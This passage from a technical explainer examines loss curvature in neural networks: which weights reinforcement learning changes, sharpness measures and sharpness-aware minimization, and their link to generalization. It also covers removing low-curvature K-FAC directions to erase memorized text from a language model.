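- They counted the weights whose stored values had not changed at all. The share was 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.
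- They checked whether the changed weights were "principal weights". Following *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), they kept only a matrix's leading singular terms and picked the largest entries of the result. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict.

None of these measurements involves curvature. Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy because, they state, measuring curvature directly would take too much computation. They cite evidence from LIFT that perturbing these weights sharply reduces reasoning performance. That evidence makes a link to curvature plausible, but principal weights and high-curvature directions can differ.

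Suppose a linear layer with output Wx is trained with squared error. The curvature along the direction uvᵀ is the average of (v · x)², which doesn't depend on W. If W has singular values of 10 and 0.1 along the two coordinate axes, and the inputs have mean squares of 0.01 and 1 along those axes, then the principal direction (singular value 10) has curvature 0.01 and the minor one (singular value 0.1) has curvature 1.

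The theoretical argument also has a gap. Zhu and colleagues show that each training step changes the output probabilities only a little, which limits the step's length to √(2K/μ), where K is the limit on the KL divergence and μ is the lowest curvature among the directions the step can use. This limit on length allows longer steps in flat directions, but it doesn't show that training takes them, because that depends on the gradient.

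*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) proves that the gradient for a weight can't exceed the square root of its Fisher curvature multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. A weight that doesn't affect the outputs therefore gets no gradient. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the 1% of weights with the highest curvature included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the 0.1% with the highest curvature produced 85% of the improvement in math that came from training all the weights.

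This bound applies to gradients, not to how far each weight ends up moving, and Adam rescales the gradients so that its steps are more even across weights. In Shiromani's data, the changes from reinforcement learning were only slightly concentrated on weights with high individual curvature. The changes had high leverage mainly because of how changes to different weights combined, and giving them random signs removed most of that leverage.

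A map of which weights changed doesn't show these combinations. In the earlier two-weight Hessian, raising both weights has a hundred times the curvature of raising one and lowering the other, although both moves change the same two weights. An update can therefore avoid principal weights and still follow a sharp direction. DPO probably does this. Zhu and colleagues found that it also avoids principal weights, and Shiromani found that its leverage was among the highest, though the two studies used different models.

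Rounding may also explain part of the avoidance. These models store weights in a 16-bit format, in which neighboring numbers are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 but only 0.000008 apart near 0.001. A change of 0.00001 therefore alters the stored value of the smaller weight but not that of the larger one. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would seem to change less often even if training moved every weight by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding only amplifies a real bias, because the optimizer keeps its running totals in 32 bits. But they compared stored weights, so rounding affects their counts of changed weights whether or not the bias is real.

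The rotation results don't depend on rounding in this way, but they do depend on how far training moves the weights. Zhu and colleagues use a theorem showing that the leading directions rotate by an amount at most proportional to the size of the weight change. Reinforcement learning moves the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does, so some of the difference between them would appear even if both moved the weights in equally principal directions. One of their comparisons matches the two methods on math performance, but matching them on the size of the weight change would be a better test.

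Zhu and colleagues also tried to establish the cause by rotating or rearranging the weights in two layers, without changing the model's outputs, and then training the model. In those layers, the positions that changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged, but not that curvature causes it. Rotating the weights also rotates the sharp directions and leaves their curvature unchanged, so an update guided only by curvature would also change different positions.

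Training only some of the weights tests more directly which ones reinforcement learning needs to change. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights, learning slowed. When they trained only those that were small or not principal, about 70% of the weights, the results closely matched full training.

Results with small trainable add-ons called adapters are less clear. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the off-principal result and treats large entries as typically high in curvature, but does not measure the curvature. In its reinforcement learning experiments, adapters that started from the principal directions did better than adapters that started from the minor ones on seven of eight math scores. But the principal adapters collapsed at a high learning rate, which is consistent with sharp curvature but could have other causes.

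### Equal changes, unequal effects

The size of a weight change can also be misleading when we compare layers. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model to solve programming problems. Some runs rewarded any program that passed small tests, while others also required it to pass large ones. On hard problems, the lenient reward led to more programs that ran out of time or memory (17.3% against 8.7%) but fewer wrong answers and crashes (37.5% against 49.0%).

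The difference between the weights of a lenient model and a strict one gives a direction in weight space. Zheng and colleagues moved the weights along this direction, both between the two models and beyond them. The balance between slow programs and wrong ones shifted smoothly, while the share of solved problems hardly changed until the weights had moved well past either model.

This difference was spread across the whole network, with each of the 64 layers except the first two contributing a nearly equal share of its squared length. Within each layer, the change was also spread over many directions, and the top ten singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared change.

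To find out which layers mattered, Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models with some layers from the lenient model and the rest from the strict one. Swapping layers 0 to 15 or 48 to 63 had almost no effect on the number of programs that ran out of time. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the full difference between the models, and swapping only layers 24 to 31 reproduced about half of it.

Changing the middle layers therefore affected this behavior much more than changing the outer layers by a similar amount. Either the middle layers are more sensitive to changes in general, or training changed them in directions that matter more for this behavior. Adding random noise of equal length to each block of layers would help distinguish these explanations.

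## Sharpness: one number for many directions

Researchers comparing hundreds of trained models need to condense each model's many curvatures into a single number. Sharpness is the general name for a number that summarizes how much the loss rises near a model's weights. Interest in it goes back to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalize better, meaning that the model does better on new data. The intuition is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift makes little difference at a flat minimum. In this section, new data come from the same source as the training data.

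### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Only the sharpest direction |
| Trace | The sum of all the eigenvalues | Every direction, in proportion to its curvature |
| Average rise | The mean loss rise under Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ per weight | Typical random directions |
| Worst rise | The largest loss rise within a distance ρ | The most damaging direction at that distance |

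*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows how these measures are related when ρ is small. At a minimum, the average rise is ½ρ² times the trace, and the worst rise is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the gradient mostly determines the worst rise but cancels out of the average.

The same ρ means different distances in the two formulas. When ρ is 0.01 in the earlier million-weight model, noise of that size on each weight moves the weights a total distance of 10 and raises the loss by 0.55 on average. The worst rise within a distance of 0.01 is 0.05.

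The measures can also rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 weights and sit at a minimum.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | One of 100 and 999 of 0.01 | 1,000 of 1 |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 110 | 1,000 |
| Average rise, noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.55 | 5 |
| Worst rise within a distance of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Model A is more fragile if someone can choose the direction in which its weights change, while model B is more fragile under random noise. The four numbers don't show which directions are sharp, so two models with the same sharpness could lose different skills when their weights move along their sharp directions.

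### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) is a training method that tries to find flat minima. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it as a search for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low training loss. The quantity to minimize is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) notes that SAM only approximates this maximum, for efficiency. Each training step works as follows:

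1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from the new point.

Suppose the loss is 5x² + 0.05y² and the weights are at (1, 1), where the gradient is (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's uphill step moves the weights to about (1.05, 1.0005), where the gradient is (10.5, 0.10005). SAM's downhill step is therefore 5% longer than an ordinary gradient step along the sharp direction, x, and 0.05% longer along the flat direction, y.

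For small ρ, the gradient that SAM uses is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖. The added term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM roughly penalizes steep slopes. SAM can lower the curvature only where the curvature varies, so it can't do this on an exact parabola, where the curvature is the same everywhere.

The method needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. It also needs a value for ρ. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) proposes learning this value instead of fixing it in advance.

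### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that we can change a network's sharpness almost at will without changing what the network computes. They use the rescaling mentioned earlier, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by it. This works in networks that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero.

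Suppose the model f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x) has one training input, x = 1, with a target of 1 and a loss of half the squared error. For positive weights the output is w₁w₂, as in the earlier two-weight model. At any minimum, where w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. Its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0.

| Weights | Top eigenvalue | Top eigenvalue after adaptive scaling |
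|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2 |
| (1,000, 0.001) | About 1,000,000 | 2 |

All three models give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well. The trace equals the top eigenvalue here, so it changes just as much. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue.

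Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, the loss stays below 0.005 when w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given w₁, w₂ can therefore vary over an interval of width 0.2/w₁. The area of the region between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = M is 0.2 ln M, which grows without limit as M increases. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum of such a network, except those where a whole layer is zero, is infinitely flat by this definition.

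The objection rules out ordinary sharpness as a general explanation of generalization. Sharpness may still predict generalization among trained networks, because training may rarely produce such unbalanced weights. Weight decay, for example, penalizes w₁² + w₂², which is smallest at (1, 1) among the perfect solutions here.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 called adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight by the weight's own size. For small perturbations, this amounts to replacing H with

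diag(|w|) H diag(|w|),

where diag(|w|) is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of the weights. In the example, each diagonal entry becomes w₁²w₂² = 1 and the off-diagonal entries also become 1. The top eigenvalue is then 2 for every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1.

This scaling has a blind spot. A weight of exactly zero receives no perturbation, however much the loss would rise if it changed.

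Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier has one weight w, and the correct class's score leads by w on every example. The adaptive curvature is w²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising w from 4 to 8 lowers the curvature from 0.28 to 0.021, although the classifier still picks the same classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

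### Symmetries in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has symmetries that adaptive sharpness doesn't account for. Its attention layers compare "queries" with "keys" to determine how strongly each token draws on the others. This comparison depends on the weight matrices W_Q and W_K only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. We can therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and adjust W_K to keep the product the same.

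If A is diagonal, this is a set of ordinary rescalings, which adaptive sharpness handles. Other choices of A mix weights together, and adaptive sharpness can then change even though the network's output doesn't. Suppose an attention head computes one score, the dot product of two vectors q and k with 64 weights each, and the target is 1 with the same squared loss as before. If q and k are both (1, 0, …, 0), the ordinary and adaptive top eigenvalues are both 2. Rotating q and k together until all their entries equal 1/8 leaves the score and the ordinary top eigenvalue unchanged, but the adaptive one falls to 1/32.

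Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that the matrices for values and outputs have the same symmetry. In a layer with a single attention head, half of the weight space is redundant. In a layer with many heads, each head is smaller, so the redundant share is 1/(2 × the number of heads), or about 4% with 12 heads.

Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, have less of this freedom because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) explains that this breaks most of the rotational symmetry between queries and keys. The matrix A must commute with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each two-dimensional plane separately. The symmetry between values and outputs remains.

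*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes two other symmetries in networks with one hidden layer: reordering the hidden units and rescaling each unit separately. Reordering does not change the eigenvalues, because it only relabels the axes of weight space.

### Geodesic sharpness

Da Silva and colleagues propose a measure that treats all settings related by a chosen symmetry as the same model. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe the resulting space of functionally distinct transformers and show that it is well behaved at typical weight settings. Geodesic sharpness is the worst rise within a given distance in such a space. It differs from the ordinary worst rise in how it perturbs the weights:

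- It measures the length of a perturbation relative to the current weight matrices, so that the symmetry doesn't affect the length.
- It excludes movement along directions that leave the function unchanged.
- It follows geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space.

In the ReLU example, the squared length of a small change is (δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)². The only remaining direction changes both weights by the same percentage. Its geodesic multiplies both weights by eˢ, where s grows with distance. The output is then e²ˢ whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so the loss rises equally from both points at every distance.

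The geodesics for attention layers have no known exact formula, so da Silva and colleagues use a second-order approximation. They test whether the measure predicts the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance. They report Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of model pairs that fall in the same order on two measures minus the share that fall in opposite orders.

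| Models | τ, adaptive sharpness | τ, geodesic sharpness (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Correcting for the symmetry strengthened the correlation between sharpness and the gap in every case, but the sign of the correlation varied. Among the language models, the flattest had the smallest gaps, while among the image models, the sharpest did. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction, since comparing new models requires knowing which sign to expect. The language models' gaps also differed very little, ranging from roughly 0.102 to 0.108.

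A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. A model with 20% training error and 25% test error has a smaller gap than one with 10% and 20%, but it makes more mistakes on new data. This matters for the image models, because fine-tuning on ImageNet usually stops well before the training error reaches zero.

### Tests across many trained models

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, made the first large comparison of generalization measures. They tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a type of image classifier, which they trained while systematically varying common settings. Later papers emphasize different parts of the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the study found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization on small image datasets. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues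 (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, emphasize that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398 on a version of Kendall's τ. A τ of 0.398 means ranking about 70% of pairs of networks correctly.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, but these models had almost the same test error, so there was little variation to predict.

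They also trained 200 ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, and 200 vision transformers on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, keeping only models with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharpness predicted test error well. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another.

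Such a reversal is easy to produce. Suppose three models trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%, while three trained without it have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 6%, 7% and 8%. Within each group τ is 1, but across all six models it is −0.2. So even when sharpness helps to compare models trained in similar ways, it can be misleading for models trained differently.

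Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that no single measure can work for all data. They study a linear model whose coefficients β are the entry-by-entry product of two weight vectors, u and v. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness to the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) therefore have a lower average sharpness than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) but a higher worst-case sharpness. The average measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter in the true relationship, and the worst-case measure is better when all inputs matter about equally.

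### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that generalization depends on how unevenly curvature is spread. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and define sharpness as

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α,

the negative of the Rényi entropy. The order α is a positive number other than 1 that controls how much the largest eigenvalues count.

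In model B above, all 1,000 shares are equal, which gives −6.9, the lowest possible value for 1,000 eigenvalues. Model A scores −4.7 with α = 0.5 and −0.28 with α = 1.5. Because the measure uses only shares, multiplying every eigenvalue by a million doesn't change it. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it either, but it also doesn't measure the overall level of curvature.

Rescaling individual units can change Rényi sharpness. Suppose a layer has two hidden units that respond to different inputs and have equal curvature. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but reduces that unit's curvature a hundredfold. With α = 0.5, the layer's Rényi sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.18.

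Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and vision transformers on three small image datasets, varying the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay. They report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than other measures did, including the trace and adaptive sharpness. However, for each plot they chose the order α that gave the highest correlation, which inflates the result. If ten measures were unrelated to the gap and to each other, the highest τ among them across ten models would average about 0.4 by chance. The inflation should be smaller here because Rényi sharpnesses of different orders are related to each other. A fair test would still fix α before looking at the gaps.

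The paper gives a rule for choosing α from the shape of a layer's spectrum, and the rule's choice matched the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Applying the rule to new models would be a better test. The perturbation radius for the SAM-style measures was also tuned, but the trace has no parameter to tune.

### The scale of the perturbation

Cheng and colleagues trained 590 models in 12 combinations of architecture, optimizer and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They kept the 455 whose training loss was at most 0.01. For each model, they computed the adaptive trace and top eigenvalue in the usual way, and then again from the loss after a large perturbation. For the trace, this second version adds noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size and divides the average loss rise by 0.5². For the top eigenvalue, it searches for the direction v that maximizes

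[L(w + σ|w|v) + L(w − σ|w|v) − 2L(w)] / σ²,

where v has length 1, |w| scales each entry, and σ = 0.5.

The table shows how often the sharper of two models had the smaller generalization gap, which is the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, this would happen about 50% of the time. "Without normalization" means that the network lacks the layers that keep its activations at a standard scale.

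| Models | Trace, tiny scale | Top eigenvalue, tiny scale | Trace, large scale | Top eigenvalue, large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55% | 57% | 13% | 27% |
| VGG13 | 63% | 64% | 21% | 33% |
| ResNet18 without normalization | 63% | 60% | 19% | 30% |
| VGG13 without normalization | 57% | 56% | 18% | 28% |
| WideResNet | 46% | 42% | 6% | 12% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 77% | 27% | 55% |
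| WideResNet without normalization | 58% | 60% | 46% | 49% |
| Vision transformer without normalization | 39% | 39% | 32% | 27% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the perturbation scale matters much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. Averaged over these eight groups, the two tiny-scale measures were wrong 58% and 57% of the time, and the two large-scale measures 23% and 33%. The choice of statistic still makes some difference at the large scale, but the two large-scale measures also move the weights by very different distances. Relative to the size of the weights, the noise in the trace measure is √n times as long as the step in the eigenvalue measure, or more than 3,000 times as long for a ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights.

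Output scale may explain why tiny perturbations work so poorly. All these models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their curvature is small mainly because they are confident. As in the one-weight classifier above, a model can lower its adaptive sharpness just by increasing its outputs. A large perturbation is more likely to change the predicted class, so it can show how robust the model's predictions are.

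### Adding a second factor

Cheng and colleagues also paired each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector or the size of the model's output scores. They compared two models only when one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often that model had the larger gap.

For ResNet18, the tiny-scale trace alone was wrong 55% of the time, and output size alone was wrong 26% of the time. Together they were wrong for only 1.2% of the pairs that counted, compared with about 30% expected if their errors were independent. The combination therefore contains information that neither measure has alone, which fits the explanation based on output scale. Large-scale sharpness and output size together were wrong for 1.5%, compared with 5% expected if their errors were independent.

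These percentages leave out every pair in which one model was flatter but the other was simpler. The results don't include how many pairs remained, so a low error rate could be based on a small share of the comparisons. A linear regression on both factors uses all the models. With large-scale trace and output size, it explained 95% of the variation in the gap for ResNet18, but only 32% for WideResNet without normalization, for which no combination of measures worked well.

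The definition of the gap also gives output size an advantage as a predictor. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and larger outputs increase the loss from every mistake. Suppose a two-way classifier is wrong on 5% of test examples, each time scoring the wrong class 4 higher than the right one. Doubling all its scores raises the test loss from about 0.2 to 0.4 without changing any of its answers. Output size could therefore predict the gap in loss well and still be a poor guide to accuracy.

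### Lowering sharpness and explaining generalization

The weak correlations are consistent with the success of SAM. As Cheng and colleagues emphasize, penalizing a quantity during training can be useful even if that quantity doesn't explain why some models generalize better than others. For example, weight decay, which penalizes the length of the weight vector, often improves test performance, even though rescaling a ReLU network can change that length without changing the function.

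Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with several versions of SAM, including their own method, Rényi SAM. Another version, Eigen-SAM, is designed to reduce the top eigenvalue more directly.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary | SAM | Adaptive SAM | Eigen-SAM | Rényi SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
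| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| ResNet50, TinyImageNet | 59.6% | 60.7% | 62.6% | Not tested | 63.3% |

All the SAM methods gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training. But ordinary training used about half as much computation as SAM, because Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of passes through the data. Eigen-SAM did no better than SAM, which suggests that a lower top eigenvalue is not the main reason SAM helps.

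The success of Rényi SAM is also only weak evidence for Rényi sharpness, because the method replaces the Hessian with the squared entries of the average gradient to save computation. These squares are all zero at a minimum of the loss, whatever the curvature.

In the ReLU example, SAM can lower sharpness without improving the model. Ordinary gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a model that starts near (10, 0.1) stays near it. SAM's uphill move shrinks this difference with each update, so the weights slowly drift along the set of near-perfect solutions toward (1, 1), and the top eigenvalue falls from about 100 to about 2. The model still computes nearly the same function, so its test error hardly changes.

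Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that flatness guarantees good generalization in some settings, but that in other settings some of the flattest models generalize badly.

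## Capability loss: different skills depend on different directions

Researchers can remove chosen directions from a trained model's weights and see which benchmark scores fall. This shows which skills the model loses when its weights change, which a sharpness score can't show. Merullo and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data, by removing the weight directions with the lowest K-FAC curvature.

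### Removing the flattest components

They edited the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In each edited weight matrix W, they kept only the sharpest K-FAC directions that together account for 60% of the matrix's total curvature. They did this by writing W as a weighted sum of all its K-FAC directions, where the direction uvᵀ has the coefficient uᵀWv, and setting the other directions' coefficients to zero.

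The removed directions can therefore hold up to 40% of the curvature, so they are flat only compared with the ones that remain. Merullo and colleagues tried editing many of the 32 MLP layers, up to three at a time. They chose layers 23, 24 and 25, and edited two of the three matrices in each (the "gate" and "up" projections). They used known memorized passages to make this choice, but the edit itself requires no examples of what to remove.

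One memorization test gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous historical quotes with the last eight tokens missing. The evaluation also included standard benchmarks.

| Skill | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied ("open book") | 93–99% |
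| Factual questions without a source ("closed book") | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

These ranges cover selected benchmarks, and individual tasks vary more. Within BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the model kept 40% of its score on multi-step arithmetic and 63% on counting objects. The largest gain was on Boolean expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. Some of that gain may be chance, since it is the largest among 27 tasks.

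Measuring scores as a share of the original also makes losses look smaller on tests where guessing works. Boolean expressions are either true or false, so guessing would score 50%, which is 65% of the original score. Guessing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, would score close to zero. But guessing can't explain the whole ordering. On BoolQ, a set of open-book yes/no questions, the score fell only from 86.3% to 85.4%, so the model kept 98% of its original margin above chance.

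The damage to math seems to be mainly in the calculations. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the edited model's math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Accuracy changed little on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the names of companies' chief executives.

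*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, suggests that arithmetic uses some of the same parts of the model as memorized text. Merullo and colleagues' activation measurements support this, since inputs from simple arithmetic problems interacted with the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text did. This doesn't show that the model has memorized the answers because, as they acknowledge, a precise calculating mechanism that few inputs use would also lie in flat directions.

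### The cost in perplexity

The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, a loss increase of 0.18 nats per token. Merullo and colleagues compared it with two other edits that raised perplexity by a similar amount. The first, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off by training on a list of passages to forget. The second removes the smallest terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) and uses no data.

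| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet did much worse on the quotes, which were not on its list. The SVD edit did about as well as K-FAC, which is surprising because principal directions are not necessarily sharp. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of direction may overlap in practice, if training makes a matrix most sensitive to the inputs that vary most. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, which still recited 28% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 40% after the SVD edit.

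### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies found that memorized examples have high curvature. If a model has stored a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights means it can no longer reproduce the passage, and the loss on that passage rises sharply. It therefore seems odd that removing flat directions erases memorized text.

This is because the earlier studies measured the curvature of the loss on one example, while K-FAC averages over many. Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 examples, each along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular to each other. The curvature along each direction is 100 for the example that uses it and zero for the rest. All the examples also use one shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for every example.

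| Direction | Curvature for an example that uses it | Average curvature | Rise in that example's loss after a step of 0.1 | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized example's own | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Shared by all examples | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The memorized direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one for a single example, but only a hundredth as sharp when curvature is averaged over examples. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual sharp directions largely cancel, but it is more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them, because Fisher curvature is never negative and so can't cancel.

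The argument works only if different memorized examples use different directions. If 100 of them shared one direction, that direction's average curvature would be 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1, the same as the general direction's.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this condition in small image classifiers. They trained one on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize, and another on photographs of which 10% had wrong labels. Then they removed the nine sharpest directions of a single memorized example and measured accuracy on the others. The mislabeled photographs depended on largely separate directions, since accuracy on their wrong labels stayed at 99.8%. Accuracy on the noise images fell to 75.6%, so those images shared some directions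 with each other.

Bernstein and colleagues also repeated the main edit with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer instead of K-FAC. When they kept only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was near its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors.

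The edit's effect also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In one of the later layers of the network with wrong labels, the edit separated memorized from ordinary examples well when the matrix came from correctly labeled images only. Including the mislabeled images weakened the separation, and eliminated it when Bernstein and colleagues edited all the layers at once. A direction's rank therefore depends on how often the network uses it on the chosen data. If the K-FAC statistics came from arithmetic problems, the directions used for arithmetic should move up the ranking, and the same edit might spare them.

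Removing memorized material can improve a model's performance on new data. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 10% random labels. Their edit reduced its use of the memorized labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in small transformers that had learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt but later overfitted to the training problems. Keeping only the sharp directions of one MLP layer made the models worse at the training problems and better at new ones. The same edit to an attention layer made them worse at both.

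Removing the noise can also remove rare but useful knowledge. In a linear model that Bernstein and colleagues solved mathematically, a weak but informative feature mixes with the directions that store memorized errors, so no cutoff removes the errors and keeps all of the feature. This could explain why the language model lost obscure facts and kept common ones.

### What it costs to delete a component

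Deleting a component is a much larger change than the small steps for which curvature is defined. If a component has coefficient c, deleting it moves the weights a distance |c| along its direction. With curvature κ, and no slope, the loss rises to second order by

½ κ c².

The formula comes from Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method for shrinking networks by removing weights. It implies that deleting a flat component can increase the loss more than deleting a sharp one.

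| Component | Curvature | Coefficient | Cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The flat component has a hundredth of the curvature, but deleting it raises the loss 100 times as much. Merullo and colleagues rank components by curvature (κ) alone, so their edit can remove components whose deletion raises the loss substantially. Ranking components by the loss increase from deleting them would raise the average loss less, but it could also preserve a flat component with a large coefficient that stores memorized text.

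The increases in loss from deleting individual components add up to the total increase only if the components don't interact. In the earlier two-weight Hessian, with 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 off it, suppose both weights equal 1. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss by about 2.5, but deleting both raises it by 10, about twice the sum of the separate increases. This happens because the weight vector lies entirely along the sharp eigenvector. Applying the formula to the two eigenvectors instead of the two weights gives exactly 10.

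*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies the formula to K-FAC directions, which interact much less than individual weights do. This made one image classifier ten times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same product of curvature and squared size to prune language models, but it scores individual weights and estimates curvature from the optimizer's running average of squared gradients.

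An accurate estimate of how much deleting a component changes the average loss can still be wrong for a particular skill. If the skill's own loss has a slope along the component, deleting it changes that loss in proportion to c instead of c². Bernstein and colleagues also caution that deleting components can move the weights too far for local curvature to predict the effect reliably.

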